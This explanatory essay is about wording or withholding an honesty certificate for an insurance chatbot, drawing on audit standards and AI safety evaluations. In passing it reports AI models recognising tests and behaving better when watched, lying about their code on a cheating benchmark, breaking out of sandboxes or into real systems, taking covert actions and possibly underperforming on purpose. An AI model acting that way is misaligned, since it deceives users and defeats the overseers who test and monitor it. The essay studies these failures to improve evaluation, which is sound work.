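Staged tests and field evidence barely change the odds between the ordinary assistant and one that differs only by telling a grave lie in one conversation per million. A sample of 100 conversations has a 99.99% chance of missing that lie, and even a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance. Staged tests will miss it too unless they recreate the situation that triggers it without the assistant recognising the test.

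### Who sets the prior

The 10% in this example is a prior, a probability that somebody has to choose before seeing the evidence. Field audits can soon make up for a poor choice if the suspected lies are common. The table uses the same two assistants and the same graders.

| Prior probability of a test-recogniser | After 100 clean audits | Clean audits needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 81 |
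| 50% | 4.8% | 154 |
| 90% | 31% | 228 |

A reader who starts out 90% sure that the model is a liar needs only 147 more clean audits than one who starts at 10%. If the model lies only one time in a million, no realistic number of audits would bring the two readers to agree, so the starting belief matters most for rare, grave lies, which the issuer knows least about.

The developer knows most about how it trained the model, but also has the most to gain from a low prior. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) at least presents "Prior expectations" as a separate claim, drawing on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned models even on purpose. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's summary, Anthropic considers any model trained under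 its current practices "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, which one reader might take to mean 1% and another 20%.

An issuer should therefore publish the prior as a number, say who chose it and why, and fix it before the audits begin. It should publish the strength of the field evidence separately, here 20 to 1 against a test-recogniser, so that readers can apply it to their own priors. The testing body is a better choice than the insurer to set the prior. After some years, the testing body's record of provisional certificates might show how often assistants that passed their tests later failed with customers.

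Outside reviewers can challenge a prior only if they can see what it is based on. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. They expect different terms in future. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can find weak arguments in it, but they cannot check the underlying data.

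### How OpenAI and Anthropic combine their evidence

Both companies rely on several kinds of evidence but weigh them largely by judgement. OpenAI's December 2026 post describes three approaches. Fixed sets of tasks track known failures from one model to the next. Observations from training and real use cover a wider range of work, including the company's own research. Auditor agents look for failures too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use.

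When the agents find a failure that the fixed tests missed, OpenAI confirms it and builds a new test. It also checks whether results on the fixed tests still match behaviour in deployment. The company says it combines these results with controlled experiments when it decides whether to train or deploy a model, and that it plans to make the agents' findings a core part of its safety cases. It does not explain how much weight it gives each kind of evidence or what it does when they disagree, so an outsider could not reproduce its decision. A certificate needs to state a rule for both, because its readers did not see how the issuer reached its judgement.

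Kumari reports that Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by building them from real internal transcripts, but also intends to keep "parallel lines of argument" that don't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in deployment. Even if a model recognised every test, monitoring could still catch it misbehaving in real work.

Staged tests and field evidence may be less separate than they appear. According to Kumari, Anthropic also says that models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe. A model that can recognise a test might use the same skill to find work that nobody monitors. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk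 Report* that the company concedes many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. He adds that the evidence for the first claim comes from evaluations, which a model with such abilities might recognise, though he finds some reassurance in readings of the models' internal states.

The report also argues that a model would probably have to attempt serious harm many times, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If a monitor misses 90% of attempts and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses 50 in a row is about 0.5%. But if the model uses a method the monitor can't detect, the monitor will miss all 50. thezvi doubts the argument partly because dangerous attempts might not stand out from the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

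### When graders fail together

The insurance certificate has the same weakness if one AI grader scores both the staged answers and the field sample. In the Bayesian example, 100 clean audits reduced the probability that the assistant is a test-recogniser from 10% to 0.6%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the grader cannot recognise this assistant's lies, perhaps because it accepts misleading omissions. The probability then falls only to about 1.6%, and it stays above 1% however many more answers the same grader checks. Clean staged tests scored by that grader would not help either.

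The testing body can give two graders the same planted lies to check whether they miss the same ones. Suppose each catches 60 of 100. If their mistakes are independent, about 16 lies should get past both, so together they would catch about 84. If 35 get past both, together they catch only 65, five more than either grader alone. Graders built on the same model, or trained on the same examples, are likely to miss many of the same lies. The planted lies should therefore come from several sources, including people who have not seen the grading instructions.

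Independent graders can catch lies only in the conversations they receive. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the automated search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which staff found while preparing transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious. It is reassuring that it found the known cases again, but Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models and could share their blind spots.

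Anthropic has since acknowledged both problems to investors. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company said in an October 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and that AI systems that assess other models have themselves misbehaved.

For some lies, the insurer has evidence that doesn't depend on a grader's reading of the conversation. For example, the claims department may pay a claim that the assistant had told the customer was invalid. The testing body could list every such case and compare the assistant's answer with the documents it had retrieved, to separate lies from honest mistakes. This list would miss customers who believed the assistant and never filed a claim. To find them, the insurer could ask its claims staff to assess a random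 sample of these unfiled claims without seeing what the assistant had said.

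## What should the text of a certificate say?

Depending on its evidence, the issuer can use one of four statements in place of "The assistant is certified honest", which an insurer would probably like to print beside its chat window. Taken strictly, that wording means the assistant is never dishonest, so one lie among the year's 1.2 million answers would make it false. It could also mean only that somebody approved of the assistant, which would be true however often the assistant lied.

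The issuer should also meet the standard of honesty it applies to the assistant, which rules out misleading people as well as stating falsehoods. A certificate fails that standard if every word is accurate but most customers come away with a false belief. For each statement, the issuer should therefore ask what would make it false and what a hasty reader would wrongly infer from it.

### Four statements for the insurance assistant

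If the testing body has only its staged tests, it can write:

"In March 2027, our graders found no dishonest answers in version 3's replies to 3,000 test questions. The assistant may have recognised the tests, and it may be more or less honest with customers."

This wording is false if the graders found a dishonest answer and the issuer left it out, if the testers used a different version of the assistant, or if they asked 5,000 questions and reported only the best 3,000. The assistant's behaviour with customers can't make it false, even if it tells them 5,000 lies a month. A hasty reader may still infer that the assistant will be honest with her. She may also read "found no dishonest answer" as "gave no dishonest answer", although graders miss some dishonest answers.

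The word "test" also covers very different conditions. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), one line about a benchmark sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating. The issuer should therefore publish the instructions that its testers gave the assistant.

If the issuer is prepared to defend a gap allowance of one percentage point, it can write:

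"If nothing the assistant can detect differs in frequency by more than one percentage point between our tests and customers' questions, then at most 1.1% of its answers to customers are dishonest, at 95% confidence. We cannot prove that condition, but none of the detectors we tried found a larger difference."

The first sentence is hard to refute because it is false only if the condition holds and the rate is still above 1.1%. If a critic shows that the assistant can separate the two by 30 points, the condition fails, which makes the sentence useless but not false. The certificate includes the claim about detectors because a critic with the data can check it.

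Many readers will remember the 1.1% and forget the "if". Some will think the 95% covers the condition too. An issuer that doubts the condition should not publish this version, because customers will reasonably assume the issuer thinks the condition is likely to hold.

After a year of use, the testing body can audit real conversations. Suppose its graders confirm lies in 12 of 10,000 random conversations and catch 60 of 100 planted lies. The ceiling is then about 0.42% at 95% confidence. The issuer can round that up to 0.5%, but not down to 0.4%:

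"From April 2027 to March 2028, at most 5 in 1,000 of version 3's web chats contained a lie, at 95% confidence."

This statement is false if more than 1,200 of the year's 240,000 chats contained a lie. The testing body could miss this if it drew an unlucky sample, if the insurer withheld records, or if the assistant's own lies were harder to catch than the planted ones.

A customer might wrongly assume that the figure applies to next year, or to her own situation. If ten of the 12 lies came from the 200 sampled chats in which customers disputed a refused claim, the confirmed rate in disputes would be 5%, ten times the certified ceiling. People may also use the ceiling to rank insurers. If a rival's auditors read only 500 chats and found no lies, then before any correction for missed lies the rival's ceiling would be 0.6%, compared with 0.19% for this assistant. The rival's ceiling would be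 higher only because its auditors read fewer chats, and its assistant could easily be the more honest of the two.

The fourth version combines field evidence with staged tests:

"We are 95% confident that at most 5 in 1,000 of version 3's web chats from April 2027 to March 2028 contained a lie. Lies were much more common when customers disputed a refused claim, occurring in 10 of the 200 disputes in our sample. We cannot give a reliable rate for medical emergencies abroad. We found no lies in the 12 real emergencies or in 300 staged ones, but the assistant may have recognised the staged ones as tests."

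This version can be false in more ways because each part makes its own claim. The particular danger is that a reader will add the 12 real emergencies to the 300 staged ones. The ceiling for emergencies would be about 1% if all 312 were real, but it is 22% when based only on the 12 that were.

The issuer can reduce this danger by rating its confidence in each part separately. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model cannot hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", because a staged temptation is less informative when a model can recognise it as artificial. Putting the same label beside the sentence about emergencies would warn customers to trust that sentence less than the overall rate.

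### Details that every version needs

Customers need only a few sentences, but critics and other auditors need enough detail to check the certificate's claims. The table shows what the issuer could publish with the combined version.

| Item | Entry for the insurance assistant |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | At most 0.5% of conversations contained one or more lies |
| Behaviour and scoring rule | A lie contradicts the documents or logs available to the assistant, or misleads by leaving out part of them. Two graders confirmed each case, and none remained undecided |
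| Model version and settings | Version 3, with its instructions, documents, tools and filters listed by date |
| Population | All 240,000 web chats from April 2027 to March 2028, but no phone calls or emails |
| Sample size | 10,000 random conversations, all 12 real emergencies and 300 staged ones |
| Ceiling and confidence | 0.42% at 95% confidence, rounded up to 0.5% |
| Grader sensitivity | Graders caught 60 of 100 planted lies |
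| Gap allowance (δ) | Not needed for the overall rate. None assumed for emergencies, so no rate given |
| Evidence of test recognition | The assistant's reasoning mentioned a test in 21 of the 300 staged emergencies. Nobody measured unvoiced recognition |
| Expiry and revocation | Expires on 31 March 2029 or when the model, instructions or filters change. Revoked if a monthly audit of 3,000 answers confirms nine or more lies |

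The entry for δ matters even when the issuer has not chosen a value. If an issuer gives a rate for customers based on staged tests and does not mention δ, it has in effect assumed that δ is zero.

Several of these items match Anthropic's advice to evaluators. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic recommends comparing AI graders with human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Anthropic also warns that scores can change with seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how evaluators arrange the options. "Settings" should therefore include the test's format as well as the assistant's configuration.

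The scoring rule should specify what the graders read. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark for cheating, the automated graders flagged a few attempts. After skimming them, peralice suspected the graders were faulty, because the model's account of its work was so convincing. A closer look showed that Fable had lied, claiming its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. An insurance grader who reads a chat without the documents and logs could make the same mistake and clear a real lie.

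The entry on test recognition should name the method used, because all current methods have gaps. Kumari reports that Anthropic considers its own ways of measuring evaluation awareness imperfect. The 21 mentions in the table are therefore a minimum, and the issuer should not suggest that the assistant believed the other 279 emergencies were real.

### The TRACE report

TRACE, the audit procedure that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, produces a similar document. The auditor first quotes the developer's claim word for word. She records which behaviour the claim is about, how graders score that behaviour, whether a higher or lower rate is safer, and whether the claim is about a possibility, a rate or a threshold. She then checks how easily people and models can tell the test contexts from ordinary ones, and collects any signs that the model recognised the tests. Next, she reruns the tasks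 in contexts that resemble ordinary use and removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour.

At the end, she writes a restricted-claim report, which prints the original claim beside the version that the evidence supports and gives the reason for the change. For the insurance assistant's staged tests, it might contain this:

| Original claim | Restricted claim | Reason |
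|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dishonest | Graders found no dishonest answer to 3,000 staged questions | Nobody has measured whether the assistant is as honest with customers |

Vishwarupe and colleagues try this on the anti-scheming training that OpenAI and Apollo Research studied. The original claim is that, after training, the model schemes no more often than some acceptable limit. They restrict this to the claim that training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions, because part of the improvement depended on the model's awareness of being tested. The tests alone therefore cannot establish a lasting reduction in deployment.

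TRACE's minimum reporting requirements overlap heavily with the list above but add some useful items. The auditor must fix the threshold in advance, so that nobody can choose one the system happened to meet. She must also list the cases she excluded and give a separate result for each behaviour rather than one figure for the whole model. The full report also gives the share of the original tests that she reran in ordinary contexts. If the testing body reran only 150 of its 3,000 questions, readers should know that the comparison covers 5% of them.

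A certificate needs a test with planted lies, an expiry date and grounds for revocation, none of which are in the minimum requirements. The requirements do cover uncertainty in the scoring, and Vishwarupe and colleagues advise auditors to repeat their audits as models and methods change. A researcher reading a system card can look up the date and judge whether the results are still relevant, but a customer who sees a certificate beside a chat window will assume that it is current.

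Printing both claims also exposes what Vishwarupe and colleagues call "restricted-claim shopping", in which a developer keeps rewording a claim until the evidence no longer contradicts it. They concede that this protection works only if readers notice the new claim is weaker. They propose a public registry that gives each claim an identifier and records its current status. An insurer could link its certificate to the registry entry, so customers could see whether the testing body had since withdrawn the claim.

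The side-by-side table is better suited to auditors than to customers. A customer who glances at it may remember the stronger claim on the left, which the auditor rejected. The page beside the chat window should therefore show only the restricted claim and link to the full report.

### How developers word their findings

Developers often describe test results as facts about the model. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. A reader who sees only the phrase will not know that it has this narrower meaning.

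OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model available, but the model's system card supported a narrower claim. In simulations of OpenAI employees' coding work, Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That comparison could not show that Astra was better aligned than a rival such as Claude Fable 5.1. Critics asked OpenAI to write "better on the evaluations" if that was what it meant. An OpenAI employee agreed that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment, but maintained that Astra was in a real sense more aligned than Sol.

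He may be right, but the tests allow another explanation. In one set, OpenAI gave the models difficult hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Critics suspected that Astra had recognised the trap, which would also produce a score of zero. OpenAI did explain that the figures described test conditions without the usual safeguards, not normal use. A headline of "made no attempt in our tests" would have made clear that the result came from tests, which "most aligned" did not.

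The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports test recognition directly, but the result is hard to interpret. Awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. According to cheema, this figure counts transcripts that the judge model scored 6 or higher on a scale from 1 to 10. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that this does not make clear how often the model recognised a test. The scale explains part of the problem. Scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence of awareness, but also awareness with no connection to anything the model did. The model could therefore have recognised far more than 43% of the tests, and the published share would not reveal it.

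The second objection, that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, matters more for a certificate. A "concrete choice" could be refusing a bribe the model would otherwise have taken, which would make the test score misleading, or ending a reply with a remark about the test, which might not affect the score. If the insurance assistant had the same result on its 3,000 staged questions, awareness would have shaped about 1,290 answers, and the issuer would not know whether it had made them more honest.

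The issuer could make such a finding clearer by writing: "In 43% of test transcripts, a judge model found that the assistant's awareness of the test influenced a choice. We do not know how many other tests the assistant recognised, or whether this awareness made it more or less honest." The second sentence prevents readers from treating 43% as the rate of recognition or dishonesty.

When Anthropic changed its assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" and explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Readers learn the direction of the change and the reason for it, but not how large a risk counts as "low", and two readers' estimates could differ by a factor of ten. A certificate about everyday answers can avoid this problem, because an issuer that has audited thousands of such answers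 can give a number.

The numbers in a certificate must also support its claims. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* criticises Anthropic's claim that using Mythos 5.2 internally does not double the speed of its AI research. Anthropic's best estimate was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When it refitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 results were 2 or higher. Anthropic could honestly believe that the true factor was below 2, but a reader who saw only the conclusion could not tell how close it was. An insurer would make the same mistake if it certified "fewer than 1 in 1,000" on a best estimate of 0.09% when the ceiling was 0.12%.

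The same card presents the argument about alignment risk as a list of changes since the previous model. thezvi finds this reasonable given how often models come out, but worries that the company could dismiss each small change and keep using the argument after it has stopped being credible. A certificate could lose credibility in the same way. If the issuer renewed it for five versions in a row, each time because the new version was "at most 0.02 percentage points worse", the rate could rise by 0.1 points in total, as much as the insurer's whole ceiling of 1 in 1,000. Each renewal should therefore restate the full rate and base it on new evidence.

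### Complete conditions and readable ones

If the issuer prints all ten rows of conditions beside the chat window, a customer who wants to know about physiotherapy will probably skip them. Printing none will mislead her, so the issuer has to choose which condition goes in the headline.

The headline of a certificate should include the condition that most affects the claim. In the version that depends on indistinguishability, increasing the confidence level from 95% to 99% would raise the ceiling on the test rate from 0.1% to about 0.15%, while increasing the gap allowance from one point to ten would raise the ceiling for customers from 1.1% to 10.1%. The gap allowance therefore belongs in the headline, and the reason for choosing 95% can go in the full report. In the test-only version, the main condition is that the evidence comes from tests. In the field-bounded version, it is the period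 covered, and in the combined version, it is the much higher rate in disputes.

When people repeat a claim, they can easily drop any conditions that aren't in the headline. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) is accurate and gives the conditions in its text. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The article adds that Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Someone who reads only the title learns that the model breaks out of sandboxes less, but not that the evidence comes from tests or that the model often suspects it is being tested.

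An insurer's marketing department has a stronger reason than a journalist to shorten the claim. The issuer's contract should therefore forbid the insurer from quoting less than the full headline sentence. It should also forbid a badge that says only "certified honest", since a badge has no room for a condition. The badge could instead say "Honesty audit: read the result" and link to the statement.

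The details below the headline can add precision, but they should not reverse its message. If a fact in the table would make a customer stop relying on the assistant, it belongs in the headline. Suppose the graders had caught only 5 of 100 planted lies. An issuer that wrote "our graders found almost no lies" in the headline and gave that figure only in the table would mislead nearly everyone, even though it had disclosed everything.

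The issuer can also test the wording before publishing it. It could show 200 customers the test-only statement with the warning about real use in the main text, and another 200 the same statement with the warning in a footnote. It would then ask both groups whether the testers had examined real customers' chats, and how many lies they would expect in 1,000 such chats. The correct answer to the second question is that the number cannot be worked out from the statement. If 30% of the footnote group gave a number, compared with 15% of the other group, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the issuer should keep the warning in the main text while still trying to reduce the 15%.

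A customer may understand that the evidence came from tests and still rely on the assistant as if it had come from real chats. The issuer should therefore also give its volunteers a practical choice, such as whether to accept the assistant's statement that a claim is invalid or check the policy first. The certificate gives no rate for real use, so if volunteers who have read it check less often than those who have not, its wording is still creating trust that the evidence does not support.

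## When should no certificate be issued?

An issuer should refuse a certificate if its evidence shows that the assistant fails the standard, or if it has too little evidence to say anything useful about how the assistant behaves with customers. Customers need to know which reason applies, because a failure and a lack of evidence call for different reactions. Financial auditors have separate names for the two outcomes and rules for publishing both.

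### The auditor's four opinions

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets out the rules for auditors' opinions in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*. If a company's accounts are sound, the auditor gives an unqualified opinion, which the board calls "unmodified". Otherwise, the opinion depends on whether the auditor found errors or merely lacked evidence, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects.

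| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor can respond in three ways to a material problem, meaning one large enough to affect readers' decisions. In a qualified opinion, she states that the accounts are sound "except for" a matter she describes. In an adverse opinion, she states that they are not sound. In a disclaimer, she expresses no opinion. A qualified opinion corresponds to a truthfulness certificate with a named exception, so only the adverse opinion and the disclaimer correspond to refusing a certificate.

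A problem can be pervasive even if it affects few items, because the IAASB also counts problems with disclosures that are fundamental to readers' understanding of the accounts. Only 12 of the insurance assistant's 240,000 conversations a year are about medical emergencies abroad. The issuer could treat these as an exception if the insurer mainly sells home insurance. If it mainly sells travel insurance, the issuer should disclaim, because customers buy the policies largely for such emergencies and a certificate that excluded them would omit what they most need to know.

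### Grounds for withholding

Suppose the standard is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations contain a lie. The table shows the opinion each ground would usually lead to.

| Ground | Example | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling exceeds the standard, and so does the rate | 40 confirmed lies in 10,000 random conversations | Adverse |
| The ceiling exceeds the standard, but the rate may not | 2 confirmed lies in 10,000 random conversations | Disclaimer, unless a larger sample settles it |
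| Tests seem to suppress dishonesty | Lies appear when testers remove signs of a test | Disclaimer, if there is no field sample |
| No comparable real use exists | A new feature negotiates settlements | Qualified |
| The insurer refuses field access | The testing body may not read any customer chats | Disclaimer |
| Graders cannot recognise the relevant lies | They catch 5 of 100 planted lies | Disclaimer |
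| Grave cases are rare and easy to recognise when staged | Medical emergencies abroad | Qualified for a home insurer, disclaimer for a travel insurer |

A ceiling above the standard does not prove that the assistant fails it. If graders confirm 40 lies in 10,000 conversations, the true rate is above 0.3% at 95% confidence, even if they missed nothing, so the assistant has clearly failed. If they confirm two lies and caught 60 of 100 planted ones, the ceiling is 0.12% but the best estimate is about 0.03%, so the testing body should read more conversations. If it finds four lies in 20,000, the ceiling falls to about 0.09% and the assistant passes. If the insurer will not pay for the larger sample, the issuer should disclaim.

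Evidence that the assistant is more honest when tested can undermine its clean test record without showing that it fails the standard. Suppose the assistant answers 500 staged questions about refused claims, all honestly. The testers then rewrite the questions to read like customers' messages, and the assistant gives 15 dishonest answers, a rate of 3%. If it were also dishonest in 3% of real disputes, that would add only 0.06 percentage points to its overall rate of dishonesty, because disputes are 2% of conversations. The issuer therefore cannot say that the assistant fails the standard, but it can no longer use the original 500 answers as evidence that the assistant passes.

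Some new products have no record of real use to compare with the tests. If the insurer adds a feature that negotiates settlements after car accidents, there are no earlier conversations of this kind to replay. The issuer can make the feature an exception and certify the rest. If the whole product is new, the issuer should disclaim until customers have used it long enough to provide a sample.

When the insurer refuses access to customers' chats, the testing body can follow the IAASB's procedure for auditors. The auditor first asks management to remove the limit. If management refuses, she tells the people who oversee management, usually the board, and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If she finds none and undetected errors could be pervasive, she withdraws from the audit or, if she can't, declines to give an opinion. She may also need to reconsider the risk of fraud if management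 itself imposed the limit. Evidence can also be missing for reasons that don't suggest wrongdoing, such as a fire that destroys a company's accounts or a privacy law that prevents an insurer from sharing medical chats.

Poor graders can make a field sample nearly worthless, even if it contains no confirmed lies. If graders caught only five of 100 planted lies, their true sensitivity could be as low as 2%. After 10,000 conversations with no confirmed lies, the ceiling on the lie rate would then be 1.5%, 15 times the standard. The testing body should improve its graders before it audits more conversations.

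The hardest cases are serious lies in situations that rarely arise and look artificial when staged, such as medical emergencies abroad. More tests of the same kind would not solve this. The issuer has to exclude emergencies from the certificate, add a disclaimer, or find evidence from inside the model.

An auditor may also disclaim an opinion when she has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but can't judge their combined effect. The IAASB expects this to be extremely rare, but it could happen more often with AI systems. For example, an issuer might accept that graders miss some subtle lies, that it cannot read chats with attachments, and that the assistant's instructions changed in May. But if the May change made the assistant lie subtly about attached documents, all three gaps would hide the same lies.

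### Grounds for revoking

Most of these grounds can also arise after a certificate has been published. The issuer should then replace it with the opinion the new evidence supports. If a monthly audit finds enough lies to reach the threshold for revocation, an adverse opinion is appropriate. If a critic's detector finds a gap larger than the allowance, the issuer should switch to a disclaimer, because nobody has shown that the assistant is dishonest.

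The insurer's own conduct can be a reason to revoke the certificate. For example, the insurer might block the monthly audits, deploy a different version under the same number, or advertise the assistant as "certified honest" after agreeing not to. The issuer should name the breach, since customers might otherwise assume the assistant had been caught lying.

A certificate about a past period remains true after the model changes. If the insurer changes the model in May 2028, for example, the issuer only has to mark a certificate about chats up to March 2028 as describing an older version. But if the insurer turns out to have deleted conversations before the testing body drew its sample, the certificate never had proper support. The issuer should then withdraw it with effect from the date it was published and tell everyone who relied on it.

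### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 after the model often said during testing that it was being evaluated. Apollo had received early checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026, and its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. But it concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. In a summary that it co-wrote and endorsed for Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026), Apollo stated that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

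The reason was therefore partly test awareness and partly lack of time. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, dates the Opus 4.6 system card 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first had access. The same list shows that Apollo has published findings on other models that recognised its tests, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed strong evaluation awareness, and Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of awareness Apollo had observed. Apollo does not say what rate would make it refuse an assessment, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will get one.

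The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of the same model over three working days and did publish a conclusion. According to Anthropic, the institute found no sabotage of safety research in its tasks. It also listed ways this result could mislead: the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, wait until it was confident of not being caught, or behave differently because it recognised the tests.

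When the institute showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When it saw a single interaction, it recognised an evaluation 45.5% of the time. The second result is the closer comparison for an assistant that answers staged questions one at a time. An assistant with the same ability would recognise about 1,365 of 3,000 staged questions when asked, rather than the 2,400 implied by the 80% figure.

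METR reached a third kind of conclusion about Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning, including reliance on artificial tests without a thorough analysis of test awareness. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This resembles a qualified opinion, which METR could give partly because it had field evidence that did not exist when Apollo was testing. But those weeks are much better evidence against dramatic sabotage than against small lies, which can go unnoticed for years.

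### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. To do this, DeepMind argued, a model would need both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, and the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

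In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) called three parts of DeepMind's argument unjustified: its use of evaluations, its reliance on human oversight, and its reliance on testing the product without also examining the organisation that built it. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked robust top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in deployment. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance.

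The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither case involved concealment. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they show how much damage one approved change can do, but not how easily a model could cause it on purpose.

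In an auditor's terms, the review supports a disclaimer for the deployment claim. An adverse opinion would need evidence that Gemini could cause severe harm by scheming, which the reviewers did not provide. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it as exploratory research. If it was research, some missing details matter less, but the gap between the tests and deployment remains. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, and they say the shortcomings reflect the state of the field.

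### Should a certificate require access to the model's internals?

Some researchers would refuse certificates far more often. The strongest version of their argument is that behaviour alone can never justify a certificate, because a deceptive model that recognises tests can produce the same record as an honest one. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, comes close to this position for tests of whether humans could lose control of an AI system. It argues that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs must assume that models always recognise tests and that this recognition materially affects the results.

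The argument is that evaluators cannot measure from outside how often a model recognises a test without saying so, or how much that recognition changes its behaviour. In Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview, internal measurements showed unvoiced awareness of a test in 6.5% of cases, while the model voiced awareness in 0.8%. Apollo and OpenAI's anti-scheming study also needed special access, because the researchers had to edit o3's reasoning. Removing its thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

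Apollo Research asks for the model's raw reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress its model's awareness of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo suggests isolated testing environments to protect trade secrets. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this access, but its point that developers can run checks outsiders can't is easy to verify from the developers' system cards.

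The demand is too strict for the insurance assistant's common lies. A random sample of customers' chats is also behavioural evidence, and the issuer can use it to put an upper bound on how often the assistant tells such lies, without reading the model's activations. Access to internals does not guarantee a clear answer either. Anthropic had full access to Opus 4.6 and suppressed its representations of being tested, yet METR remained uncertain whether the model could hide misaligned goals.

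The case for access to the model's internals is much stronger when lies are grave and rare. In the 300 staged emergencies, the testing body could suppress the assistant's awareness of tests and see whether it started to lie. If it did, the issuer should not certify its honesty in emergencies. If it remained honest, the result would be more convincing than an ordinary test, though the suppression might have been incomplete. The insurer probably licenses the model from a developer, so it could not grant this access on its own. Drawing on other safety-critical industries, Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that when stakes are high, behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot by themselves give enough assurance.

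### Is a narrower certificate better than none?

Critics of refusing a certificate argue that it throws away useful information. A customer has to decide today whether to trust the assistant. If the testing body publishes nothing, she is left with the insurer's unaudited advertisement and cannot distinguish an assistant that answered 3,000 staged questions honestly from one that nobody has examined. The UK AI Security Institute learned enough in three days to report what Opus 4.6 did and warn readers about the limits. On this view, the issuer should narrow the claim until the evidence supports it, then publish it.

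Customers may rely on the narrow claim as if it were the broad one. Auditors face the same problem. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole generally may not give a clean opinion on one item in the same report, because the IAASB considers the two contradictory. She may, for instance, still disclaim an opinion on the year's results while giving a clean opinion on what the company owned and owed at the end of the year.

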